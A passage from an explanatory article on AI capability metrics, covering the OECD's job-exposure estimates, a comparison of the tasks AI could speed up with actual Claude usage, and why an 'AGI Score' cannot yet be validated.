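| Community and social service | 6.4 |

The gap for production is small despite the low rating for manipulation, probably because factories can standardise objects and surroundings, so many of their jobs don't require advanced robots. These figures are predictions made from the scales and aren't yet evidence that such predictions are accurate. The OECD presents them as potential exposure, not a forecast of job losses.

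Even an accurate prediction of what AI can do doesn't show how much people use it. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* compares the share of tasks on which AI could save time with the share for which people used Anthropic's Claude to a significant extent. The first share was larger in every major occupational group.

None of these studies tests the AGI Score directly, and nobody can yet, because only two models have official scores. Two points always lie on a straight line, so the AGI Score would appear to predict any other measure perfectly. Nobody has published a profile of a real model on DeepMind's ten faculties. A proper check of either framework would require scores for dozens of models and their results on real work, and the framework would have to predict those results better than a model's release date does.
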